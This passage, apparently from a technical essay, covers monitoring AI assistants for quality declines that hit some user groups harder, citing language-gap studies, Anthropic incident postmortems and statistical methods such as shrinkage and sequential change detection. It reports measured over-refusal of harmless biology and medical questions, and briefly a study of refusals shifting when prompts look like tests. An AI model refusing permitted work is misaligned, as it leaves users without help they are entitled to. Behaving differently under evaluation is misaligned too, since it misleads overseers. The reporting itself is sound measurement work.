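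Dialect also affects accuracy, at least in small models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote test questions in several varieties of English. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 5 to 16 points lower on one benchmark and 7 to 20 points lower on another. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the gap, because any rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones, and those are not counted. The drops were smaller on the full sets of questions, and generally largest in Gemma-2B, a very small model.

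Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran the broadest recent test of how models respond to people writing in a second language, in *Lost in Translation*. They took real requests written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, including content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

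A one-level improvement on one dimension went with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. A user who is weaker on several dimensions could therefore lose as much as they would by switching to a much smaller model. Some of this gap reflects missing information rather than unfair treatment, because a translation with a low content score is vague. The grader's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). Still, the pattern was similar across pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning, except that better grammar then went with slightly worse answers.

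The results for career advice are less worrying. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and a Llama model refused no requests for any of eight stated identities, though their tone and amount of hedging differed between identities. But with only 30 prompts per identity, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 11%, by the Wilson interval.

The newer studies provide less evidence about honesty than about refusals and quality. Hedging shows how confident an answer sounds, but not whether the confidence is justified. Haq and Saldías compared each completion with the original Wikipedia text and found lower similarity for users who said they were Black or Singaporean. The difference was less than 0.01 on a score where 1 is a perfect match. A completion can differ from Wikipedia and still be true, so similarity is a weak measure of honesty.

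### Gaps between languages

Recent commercial models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions in any language tested. *HealMed* (2026) counted explicit refusals in 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models, across nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 0.44% of questions overall (16 refusals), 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. If the questions were split equally among the languages, six of the 16 refusals were in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions, o4-mini one and Gemini 3 Flash none. An operator grading 50 Zulu conversations a week would see about one refusal a week at GPT-4o's rate, but could wait months for one at GPT-5.4's.

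*PowerBench* (2026) tested requests about shifting power in eight languages. It cites earlier work in which models developed in China refused questions about Chinese politics more often in Chinese than in English. Its own tests avoided that subject, and in them 22 models refused requests in Chinese about as often as the average for all eight languages.

When requests are harmful, the danger is that a model refuses too few of them. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four older open-weight models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused every prompt in English, but in Somali Llama refused only 7% and Gemma 60%. A monitor that counted every fall in refusals as an improvement would rate these models as better for Somali speakers. A model that barely understands Somali may also neither refuse nor give a useful answer, harmful or otherwise.

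Answer quality varies more than refusals do. According to *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), models gave consistently worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A model graded the answers, and graders can have language biases, so the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored better.

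On questions with fixed answers, some leading models show almost no gap between Persian and English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on 433 engineering questions in both languages. The advantage for English ranged from −0.2 points for Claude to 2.5 points for Grok, and the combined result was not statistically significant. The data could not rule out an English advantage of up to 6 points for Grok. Some answers changed between right and wrong with the language, but about equally often in each direction, so the totals hid the changes.

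The direction of a gap between groups can also depend on the model. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, found that GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher. Suppose an operator had replaced that Claude model with that GPT model. On these questions, accuracy would have fallen from 77.3% to 74.0% for users writing in English and from 83.3% to 65.7% for users writing in Chinese. The formula for uneven degradation, applied to accuracy instead of refusals, gives a difference of 14.3 points. This would have happened without either model getting worse, and an operator who looked only at the English results might have accepted the 3.3-point loss.

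### Refusals that follow the subject

An AI assistant can serve people in one profession worse because of what they ask about. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often 19 models refused harmless biology prompts based on well-known proteins and published laboratory methods. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while twelve other models refused fewer than 7%. Biologists who switched between these models would notice a large change that most other users would never see.

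Such changes also occur between versions from one company. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 10 to 15 points below Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on two medical tests, mainly because it refused questions that the older models had answered. On the questions it answered, its accuracy matched or exceeded theirs, although this comparison would overstate Fable 5's relative accuracy if the refused questions were harder than average.

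This is the clearest measured case of a new version becoming less helpful on one subject, but the test compared subjects, not users. How much a group loses depends on its mix of requests. If an update makes an assistant refuse 12 percentage points more medical questions, the refusal rate will rise by 6 points for a group whose requests are 50% medical and by 0.6 points for a group whose requests are 5% medical. Reweighting to the baseline mix would correctly still show the decline, because neither group's mix has changed.

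### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic has twice described declines in a service that people were using. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) covers the first, which involved three bugs in the systems that run its models. From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

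The errors affected some users more than others. Routing was "sticky", so after a request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was far less common for customers who reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18% of requests, or through Google's, where it affected less than 0.0004%.

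In early August, Sonnet 4's average success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 points even if every misrouted request had failed. But a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server could have had a whole conversation spoiled.

The other two bugs began on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and lasted from three days to a little over a week, depending on the model. The other made models choose the wrong next word and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. McAllister writes that each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

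Anthropic fixed the routing error on September 4, a month after it began, and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later. McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. The company's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

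### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second decline came from deliberate product changes, one of which contained a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | Period in 2026 | Where it applied |
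| --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default setting, with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour, with the same two models |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

At the end of March, someone who kept the default setting and returned to a session after lunch could have had both of the first two problems, while someone who chose a higher setting and worked without a break had neither. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

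Each change got past the company's checks for a different reason. Before the first change, internal tests showed slightly worse results but much faster responses, and Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, so the mistake was more in judgement than in detection. The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only when a session had been idle, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Several weeks of testing the third change showed no decline, and only a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation revealed a 3% drop on one test.

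Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could reproduce them. At first, the company had trouble telling their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It says that people who used the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that the public complaints came largely from developers and heavy users. These people use the product all day and know how to document a fault. A small group of occasional users, some of whom may not write in the company's working language, is much less likely to produce many reproducible examples.

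Both incidents fit the definition of uneven degradation if the groups are defined as customers of one cloud service or people who resume old sessions. Neither account compares users by language, region or any other personal characteristic, so they don't show whether such groups were affected unequally. They do give some idea of how long a decline may last. The instruction to write shorter replies was in place for four days, in which the small group in the running example would have supplied about 29 graded conversations. The operator in that example needs two to three weeks of new data to detect a jump in wrongful refusals from 4% to 12%.

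### Nobody has yet followed the groups over time

No published study appears to have followed users of one assistant for months, divided them by language or background, and measured whether the answers got worse for some of them.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) comes closest to studying how an assistant's performance changes for different groups of users. It followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through 812,650 conversations from April to September 2024, and grouped the users by how many days they used it. The researchers used a model to label whether each conversation had completed the user's task. For the same users over time, completion rose by 0% to 2%. The increase across the whole population was about three times as large, mainly because people who joined later used the assistant differently.

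Following the same people therefore helps separate changes in the assistant from changes in who uses it. The study provides little evidence about quality, though. Two human annotators agreed on whether a task was complete in only 62% of the conversations they checked, and many conversations that the model labelled incomplete had no clear task, such as those where the user wrote only "Hi". To protect privacy, Hicke and Tomlinson reported only averages over more than 200 users, which would hide many small groups.

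*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined changes over time and differences between groups separately. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more explicit instructions, and prompts from different regions differed in language and cultural content. The paper did not test whether prompts changed faster in some regions than in others.

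The data for a first attempt at detecting such uneven changes may already exist. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, sent more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions began with statements such as "I am Hispanic" or "I am a Democrat". Several models' answers shifted abruptly on September 3 and September 24, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Another shift, on October 2, coincided with an update to GPT-4o.

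Cen and colleagues analysed changes over time using only the questions without a stated identity, and they averaged the effects of identity over the whole period. They published all the responses, so someone could check whether the September 3 shift was larger for users who said they were Hispanic than for users who stated no identity. But they measured how much the content and wording of answers changed, not whether the answers got worse. Many of the changes they describe were mild rewordings, so someone would have to grade the answers before testing whether quality fell more for some groups than for others.

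## First approach: estimate small groups with help from the others

The operator in the running example has 50 graded conversations a week from the small group and 4,950 from everyone else. All of them come from the same assistant, so the 4,950 also contain some information about how it treats the small group. Hierarchical shrinkage uses that information to make the small group's estimate less noisy. Statisticians also call it partial pooling, because it falls between merging all the groups and estimating each one alone.

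The best argument for shrinkage is that small groups tend to go unmonitored without it. A rate calculated from a handful of conversations jumps around so much that people stop trusting it, and analysts then tend to drop the group or merge it with others. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that ordinary test results are least accurate for small groups, which are often minorities and for which models tend to be less reliable anyway. Shrinkage can give every group an estimate steady enough to keep on the chart. In an ordinary week of the running example, it could cut the small group's standard error from 2.8 points to 1.6, as much as tripling the number of graded conversations would. That gain depends on an assumption about how much the groups resemble one another.

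### Weighing a group's own data against the rest

Write y for the refusal rate observed in a group's n conversations. Because of chance, y misses the group's true rate with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single observation. The true rates also differ between groups. Suppose they lie around a shared mean μ with a variance of τ². The estimate is a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w·y + (1 − w)·μ

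The weight w should make the expected squared error as small as possible. Noise in the group's own data contributes w²σ²/n to that error. The shared mean is usually somewhat wrong for this group, which contributes (1 − w)²τ². The sum is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so this rule weights the group's own mean and the shared mean in proportion to their precision. Dividing through by τ² gives a form that is easier to use:

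w = n / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The shared mean counts as much as k extra conversations would. The more the groups differ, the smaller k is, so a group's own data outweigh the shared mean after fewer conversations.

Suppose the operator uses a shared mean of 4% and sets k at 100. This assumes that groups typically differ from 4% by about 2 percentage points. In week 9, the small group has 6 wrongful refusals in 50 conversations, or 12%. Its own data get a weight of one third, so the estimate is 6.7%. If the group continues at the same rate for four weeks, it has 24 wrongful refusals in 200 conversations. Its own data now get a weight of two thirds, and the estimate rises to 9.3%.

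Statisticians call the starting assumption a prior. For yes-or-no data such as refusals, a convenient prior is the beta distribution, which works like earlier counts. Here the prior is equivalent to 4 refusals and 96 answers. Adding the 6 refusals and 44 answers from week 9 gives 10 refusals in 150, which is again 6.7%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies the same kind of updating to language models' pass-or-fail test results.

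### James-Stein and empirical Bayes

Shrinkage can pay off even for someone who doubts the prior. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more means at once, shrinking all of them towards a fixed value lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true means are. (Their proof assumes normally distributed noise.) Herlihy and colleagues use a version that shrinks towards the overall mean m. For G groups it is

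estimate = m + [1 − (G − 3)σ² / Σn(y − m)²] · (y − m)

with the bracket set to zero if it comes out negative. The sum in the bracket measures how widely the groups' observed rates scatter. If they scatter no more than chance would produce, then with 20 groups the bracket is about 0.1, and every group ends up close to the overall mean. If they scatter much more, the bracket approaches 1 and the observed rates hardly move.

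But the bracket is the same for every group. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) notes that one would expect to shrink a group less when it has more data. Empirical Bayes estimation does this by giving each group its own weight. It keeps the formula for w and estimates μ and τ² from the groups, taking τ² from the scatter left after subtracting what chance explains.

James and Stein's result concerns the total error over all groups. It doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any particular group, and if a group's true rate is unusual, the adjusted estimate can be less accurate than the observed rate.

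### Adding time

To follow groups from week to week, the model needs more terms. The simplest version writes the rate of group g in week t as

rate = m + a(g) + b(t) + c(g,t)

Here m is the overall level, a(g) is group g's lasting difference from it, and b(t) is a trend shared by all groups. The group-by-time effect, c(g,t), is any further difference specific to group g in week t.

The formula for uneven degradation subtracts everyone else's change from the group's change. In this model, the level m and the lasting differences cancel because they are the same before and after, and the shared trend cancels because it is the same for everyone. This leaves only the change in the group-by-time effects. A model without those effects gives exactly zero uneven degradation for every group in every week, whatever the data contain. A chart of its estimates would show the small group rising and falling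 in step with the rest.

This mistake is easy to make because simpler models are often good estimators. Khodak and colleagues tested a method for a company whose clients all use the same AI model. It assumes that every client has the same pattern of differences between groups, and shifts the whole pattern up or down to match each client's average. It did well on one speech recognition dataset. But if weeks replaced clients, it would be the model without c.

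In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier study of multilingual models on the same grounds. That study modelled scores as the sum of separate effects for language, task and model, so it could not show that one model was unusually bad at one language. Their own hierarchical model, which covers seven open-weight models and 63 languages, adds a term for each pairing of model and language. These terms explain only 7% of the variance in scores on understanding tasks and 9% on reasoning tasks, but their typical size is 4 to 5 points of accuracy.

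These figures give a rough idea of how large a group-by-time effect could be when an operator replaces one model with another. If the two models' peculiarities are unrelated, a language's score would typically move by 6 to 7.5 points relative to what the rest of the statistical model predicts. Successive versions of one product are probably more alike than these seven models, so the usual effect of an update should be smaller.

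The time model's results depend a good deal on the scale used to add up effects. Statisticians usually use the log-odds scale, which keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. On that scale, a shared trend that raises the refusal rate from 2% to 4% for most users raises it from 6% to 11.5% for a group that started higher, even when the group-by-time effect, c, is zero. An operator who cares about percentage points should therefore calculate uneven degradation from the fitted rates rather than from c.

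The estimate also depends on how long a group-by-time effect lasts in the model. If the model treats each week's effect as unrelated to the last, it estimates each one from only 50 conversations, and four bad weeks in a row give roughly four separate estimates of 6.7%. The estimate reaches 9.3% only if the model treats the change as persistent. For a change caused by an update, a natural choice is a term that switches on at the date of the update and stays on.

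### Tests where the right answer is known

Herlihy and colleagues tested shrinkage by treating results on a large dataset as the truth and estimating them from small samples. They used 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients and a model that predicted who would return within 30 days. They repeatedly drew evaluation sets of 5,000, divided them into the 32 groups described earlier, and estimated six measures for each group, including accuracy and the share of patients flagged. Eight of the 32 groups had fewer than 10 people.

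Their own method, structured regression, estimates a group's result from its attributes. The group of older Hispanic women, for example, gets one term each for age, ethnicity and sex, and another for that exact combination. A penalty pulls these terms towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the method returns each group's observed rate, and with a very large one it returns a single average for everybody. The researchers chose the penalty that gave the best predictions on data left out of the fit.

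Across 20 evaluation sets, structured regression, James-Stein and empirical Bayes all came much closer to the truth than the observed rates. The improvement was largest in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in those groups, and empirical Bayes was marginally ahead in larger ones, but the three methods were close. Confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the truth about as often as they should. An analyst would need about 56% more data to narrow a standard interval by 20%.

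In the same experiment, Herlihy and colleagues tested the method from *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), which models the distribution of the risk scores that a predictive model gives each group, then calculates every measure from that distribution. In the original paper's tests, which estimated results for 96,229 admissions from samples of 5,000, the method was more accurate than the observed figures, most of all in the smallest groups. Herlihy and colleagues found it clearly less accurate than the other three kinds of shrinkage, and its intervals missed the true value too often. It also needs numerical scores, which a record of refused and answered requests doesn't contain.

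Herlihy and colleagues' second dataset had 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. Five commercial speech recognition systems transcribed every recording. The systems made the most errors for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Structured regression kept this order but moved the estimates for Black men and white women towards the middle. It moved them further when the researchers counted each speaker once instead of each recording, because 105 speakers provide much less evidence than 4,282 recordings.

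All these comparisons measure the average error across many groups at a single point in time. A method can have a low average error and still miss the one group that has just got worse. None of the three papers measured how soon each method would detect a decline.

### Hierarchical models of language model tests

Researchers have started to use the same methods for language models, mostly to save money on tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. In one of its examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The plain average is about 78% because there are so many more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the results for the two kinds of question.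 *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also reports that partial pooling gives steadier results than either full pooling or none, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured how much a shared distribution can help. They had 80 recorded attempts by each model at each task and used only five to estimate how consistently the model would succeed over 60 attempts. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 points with the observed rates to 1.4 with shrinkage. On mathematics sets of 30 to 53 tasks, it fell from 14.8 points to 6.6. It makes sense that thousands of tasks reveal the shared distribution better than a few dozen, though the sets differ in other ways too. An operator with 20 groups is closer to the mathematics case. On the mathematics sets, the observed rates became more accurate than shrinkage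 once there were enough attempts to measure consistency directly.

These studies pool test questions, tasks or subjects. Luettgau and colleagues mention that a hierarchical model could also compare repeated runs over time, but their examples don't do this. The case for using shrinkage on groups of users followed over time rests on the theory and on the medical and speech data.

### What if the small group really has changed?

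Shrinkage pulls real outliers towards normal just as it pulls noise. Khodak and colleagues warn that their own estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is. In the running example, the small group's true refusal rate in week 9 is 12%, but the estimate is 6.7%. Suppose the operator sets an alarm for estimates above 8%, double the normal rate. With six refusals every week, the estimate reaches 8% after two weeks and sets off the alarm only in the third.

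The problem can get much worse if the operator estimates the prior from the data. Before week 9, every group has a true rate of 4%, so the groups differ only by chance and the estimate of τ² will be close to zero. The jump in week 9 changes that estimate very little, because it affects only 50 of the week's 5,000 conversations. If the other 19 groups are equally large and the noise is average, the empirical Bayes formula gives a prior with the weight of about 500 conversations in week 9. It then estimates the small group's rate at just under 5%, because the 19 stable groups outweigh the one that changed.

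The table shows how much the results depend on the prior. Each prior has a mean of 4%, and the figure in brackets is the probability that the group's true rate is above 8%.

| Prior worth | Typical distance of a group from 4% | After one week (6 of 50) | After four weeks (24 of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 conversations | 2.7 points | 8.0% (46%) | 10.4% (90%) |
| 100 conversations | 1.9 points | 6.7% (24%) | 9.3% (78%) |
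| 500 conversations | 0.9 points | 4.7% (0.1%) | 6.3% (4%) |

With the strongest prior, the probability of a serious problem is only 4% even after four weeks at triple the normal rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a range of priors instead of a single one. Reporting all three rows of the table would be a simple version of this.

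A better source for the prior is the operator's own record of how differently groups changed after earlier updates. Differences between groups in a quiet week are a poor guide to this. Khodak and colleagues got good results from a similar kind of borrowing when they tested an income predictor in 50 US states and territories, using results from the others to improve the estimates for each one. This typically halved the error in the estimates, and it helped in all but two of the states and territories. An operator with a dozen past updates and 20 groups would have 240 changes to learn from, though most would be noisy and a rare kind of failure might not be among them.

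#### Interaction terms

A model can only shrink a group's estimate towards the pattern it assumes, so a richer pattern distorts the estimates less. In simulations by Miller and colleagues where the true results depended on combinations of attributes, a model that only added up separate effects had a much higher error than the unshrunk observed rates, even for some of the larger groups. Including the combinations in the model fixed this, but added some error when the true results didn't depend on them.

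For monitoring, the interaction between group and time is crucial. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how an operator might report it. In a pilot with 20 prompts, the study examined whether presenting a prompt as a test affects refusals differently in an instruction-tuned model. The interaction multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.6, and the probability that it was positive was close to 1. The same three figures for the interaction between "small group" and "after the update" would give an operator most of the information they need.

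Even when the model includes a group-by-time term, it shrinks each group-by-time effect towards zero, and the shrinkage is strong if most groups usually change together.

#### Heavier-tailed priors

Under a normal prior, very large deviations are almost impossible, so the model shrinks them heavily. A prior with heavier tails allows for an occasional extreme group. The penalty in structured regression acts like a heavier-tailed prior because it reduces a large deviation by a roughly fixed amount, while a normal prior reduces it by a fixed fraction.

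Another option is to mix two priors. Suppose the operator gives 95% weight to the prior worth 100 conversations and 5% to a much looser one, worth 10 conversations with a 10% refusal rate, for groups affected by some change. After six refusals in 50 conversations in the first week, the probability that the looser prior applies rises from 5% to 13%, and the estimate is 7.3%, compared with 6.7% from the first prior alone. After four such weeks, the probability is 31% and the estimate is 10.1%, compared with 9.3%. The mixture helps, but only a little in the first week, when the operator would most want it to.

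The data may also be too sparse to show that a second component is needed. Tironi and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose between one and four components. With five attempts per question, every fit on the 3,600 science questions ended up with a single component. The 5% in the example would then have to come from the operator's judgement or from past updates.

#### Tests of fit

An operator can also check whether the data support the pooling. Miller and colleagues use the pooled model and a simple description of each group's own data to predict cases left out of both, then compare how well each does. If the pooled model does worse for a group, they advise revising it or going back to the observed figures. In their simulations, this check caught the models that lacked the necessary combinations.

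Herlihy and colleagues test whether adding terms to a model improves the fit by more than chance would. In the speech data, they found strong evidence that race and gender interacted (p below 0.001) when they treated all 4,282 recordings as independent. They found no such evidence when they counted each of the 105 speakers once, and they preferred this more cautious result.

Small samples limit a fit test, as they do every other test. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between the 32 groups in the share of returning patients whom the model missed. They concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the model served everyone equally.

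#### Alarms based on probabilities

The most practical reply is to estimate the probability that the true value is beyond the limit, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend, rather than compare the estimate itself with the limit. They argue that it makes little sense to treat a result of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous when both are uncertain.

Before week 9, with the prior worth 100 conversations, there is a 4% probability that the small group's true refusal rate is above the 8% limit. After six refusals in 50 conversations, the estimated rate is 6.7%, still below the limit, but the probability that the true rate is above it is 24%. An operator who investigates whenever this probability passes 20% would act in week 9. This alarm goes off in the first week 56% of the time if the true rate is 12%, and by chance in 1.4% of weeks if the rate is still 4%.

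One rule in *HiBayES* treats two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which would be dangerous here. In week 9, the small group's 95% interval runs from about 3% to 11%, and everyone else's from about 3.5% to 4.5%. The rule would count the group as equivalent to the rest in the week its refusal rate tripled, because its interval is so wide.

For a given prior and 50 conversations, the probability rises with every additional refusal, so a probability alarm set at "above 20%" is the same as one set at "six refusals or more". Using shrinkage therefore reveals nothing in those 50 conversations that a plain count would miss. It does provide a comparable threshold for groups of every size and a steadier estimate of how large a change is likely to be.

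A hierarchical model doesn't keep false alarms rare either. Luettgau and colleagues write that such a model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything together. That is reasonable for the estimates, but an operator who used the alarm above to watch 20 groups of this size would still get a false alarm about every three and a half weeks. To control the error rate under repeated checking, the operator needs a sequential test.

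## Second approach: test the data as they arrive

Monitoring means repeating a test, which produces too many false alarms if the test is an ordinary one. An operator who tests one group every week at a 5% false-alarm rate, with new data each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which nothing changes. Some commercial tools work roughly this way. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recomputes measures of bias for each scheduled window of data and sends an alert if that window's confidence interval leaves an allowed range. Clarify evaluates each window separately, so a small excess that persists for ten windows never adds up to stronger evidence.

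The operator could instead wait for a sample of fixed size and test once. In the running example, that takes 180 new conversations, or three and a half weeks, while the assistant goes on wrongly refusing 12% of the group's requests. The wait would be just as long if the rate had jumped to 30%, even though a few days of data would reveal a jump that large. The operator also wouldn't know when to start counting, because the date of the jump is unknown.

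With a sequential test, the operator can check after every conversation and keep the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level. The test detects large declines sooner than small ones. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed language models this way because their behaviour can shift after an update or when their users change. Its examples of what to monitor include refusals and error rates for particular subgroups, but it contains no experiments.

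### Testing by betting

Many recent sequential tests take the form of a game. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before seeing each graded conversation, bets that the group's refusal rate has risen. Suppose the normal rate is 4% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 12%. The best bet multiplies the wealth by how much likelier each result is at 12% than at 4%:

- a refusal multiplies it by 0.12 / 0.04 = 3
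- an answer multiplies it by 0.88 / 0.96 ≈ 0.917

If the rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 0.917 = 1, so the bets neither gain nor lose on average. If the rate has risen to 12%, the wealth tends to grow. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality (1939). If wealth starts at 1, can't go below zero and doesn't grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, imagine 1,000 operators whose assistants have not changed, each of whom stops betting on reaching 20. Fair bets keep their average wealth at 1, so together they hold about 1,000. Each operator who reached 20 holds at least that much, so at most 50 of them, or 5%, can have done so. The limit applies however often they check, so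 an operator can stop at any time, for any reason, without raising the error rate above α.

At a refusal rate of 12%, each conversation adds an average of 0.12 × ln 3 + 0.88 × ln 0.917 ≈ 0.055 to the logarithm of the wealth. Growing from 1 to 20 requires an increase of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 54 conversations, or just over a week for this group. The true average is nearer 60, because a refusal usually carries the wealth past 20. A typical week 9, with six refusals and 44 answers, would take the wealth from 1 to about 16, and the next refusal would set off the alarm. The waiting time varies a great deal by chance, with a standard deviation of about 50 conversations.

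Most of the reduction from 180 conversations to 54 comes from this bet treating the old refusal rate as known to be 4%. The figure of 180 allowed for uncertainty about that rate. A fixed-sample test that also treated 4% as known would need about 70 conversations. Sequential testing itself lets the operator check the results at any time and detects large declines early. If the rate jumped to 30%, the same bet would raise an alarm after a dozen or so conversations.

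A bet designed for a rise to 12% is slower to detect smaller declines. If the rate rose only to 8%, that bet would take about 380 conversations to raise an alarm, while one designed for 8% would take about 184. An operator who doesn't know what size of decline to expect can split the starting wealth equally between the two bets. The alarm then takes at most about 67 conversations for a rise to 12% and 226 for a rise to 8%, so covering both adds only a modest delay.

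### Why change detectors restart

These calculations assume that the operator started the test at the beginning of week 9, but the test would have been running since week 1. An ordinary week, with two refusals and 48 answers, multiplies the wealth by about 0.14, so almost nothing is left after eight such weeks. The wealth then has to return to its starting value before it can provide any evidence of a change.

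| Start of the test | Wealth when refusals jump | Conversations to reach 20 (one group) | Conversations to reach 400 (20 groups) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 9 | 1 | 54 | 108 |
| Week 1 | 0.0000001 | 340 | 395 |

The last column applies the simple correction for testing 20 groups. Each group gets a false-alarm probability of 0.25%, so the alarm limit rises from 20 to 400.

A change detector avoids the accumulated loss by restarting. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write its rule in a form that fits the betting game:

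new wealth = multiplier × (old wealth or 1, whichever is larger)

Whenever the wealth falls below 1, the operator resets it to 1 before the next bet. The wealth is therefore about 1 when a jump occurs in week 9, no matter how long the assistant behaved normally before then.

Because the top-ups keep the wealth from running out, a chance run of refusals will eventually carry it past any limit, even if the assistant never changes. The operator therefore can't guarantee a low probability of ever getting a false alarm. Designers of change detectors instead control the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) treats change detection as an extension of sequential testing and evaluates detectors by their average run length and their average delay in detecting a real change.

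Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm limit of 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α observations. To see why, suppose a new bettor joins with a wealth of 1 at every conversation. If nothing has changed, each bettor's wealth averages 1, so after n conversations their total wealth averages n. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1,000, then on average at least 1,000 conversations must have passed. The CUSUM value equals the wealth of the richest bettor, which can't exceed the total, so the same bound applies.

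This bound is very cautious for refusals in the small group. With a limit of 20, it guarantees only 20 conversations between false alarms, but calculating from the probabilities gives about 640. The table shows approximate results for this group, assuming its wealth is 1 when the refusal rate jumps from 4% to 12%.

| False alarms the operator accepts | Alarm limit | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
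| One every 13 weeks in this group | 20 | 45 conversations |
| One a year in this group | 70 | 67 conversations |
| One a year across 20 groups | 1,400 | 120 conversations |

Even with the strictest limit, the average delay is under two and a half weeks, compared with nearly eight for the corrected test that started in week 1. Some detectors keep a fixed probability of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the delay. The average run length seems a more useful measure for a service that runs for years and whose operator can investigate an occasional false alarm.

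### Experiments with fairness audits and language models

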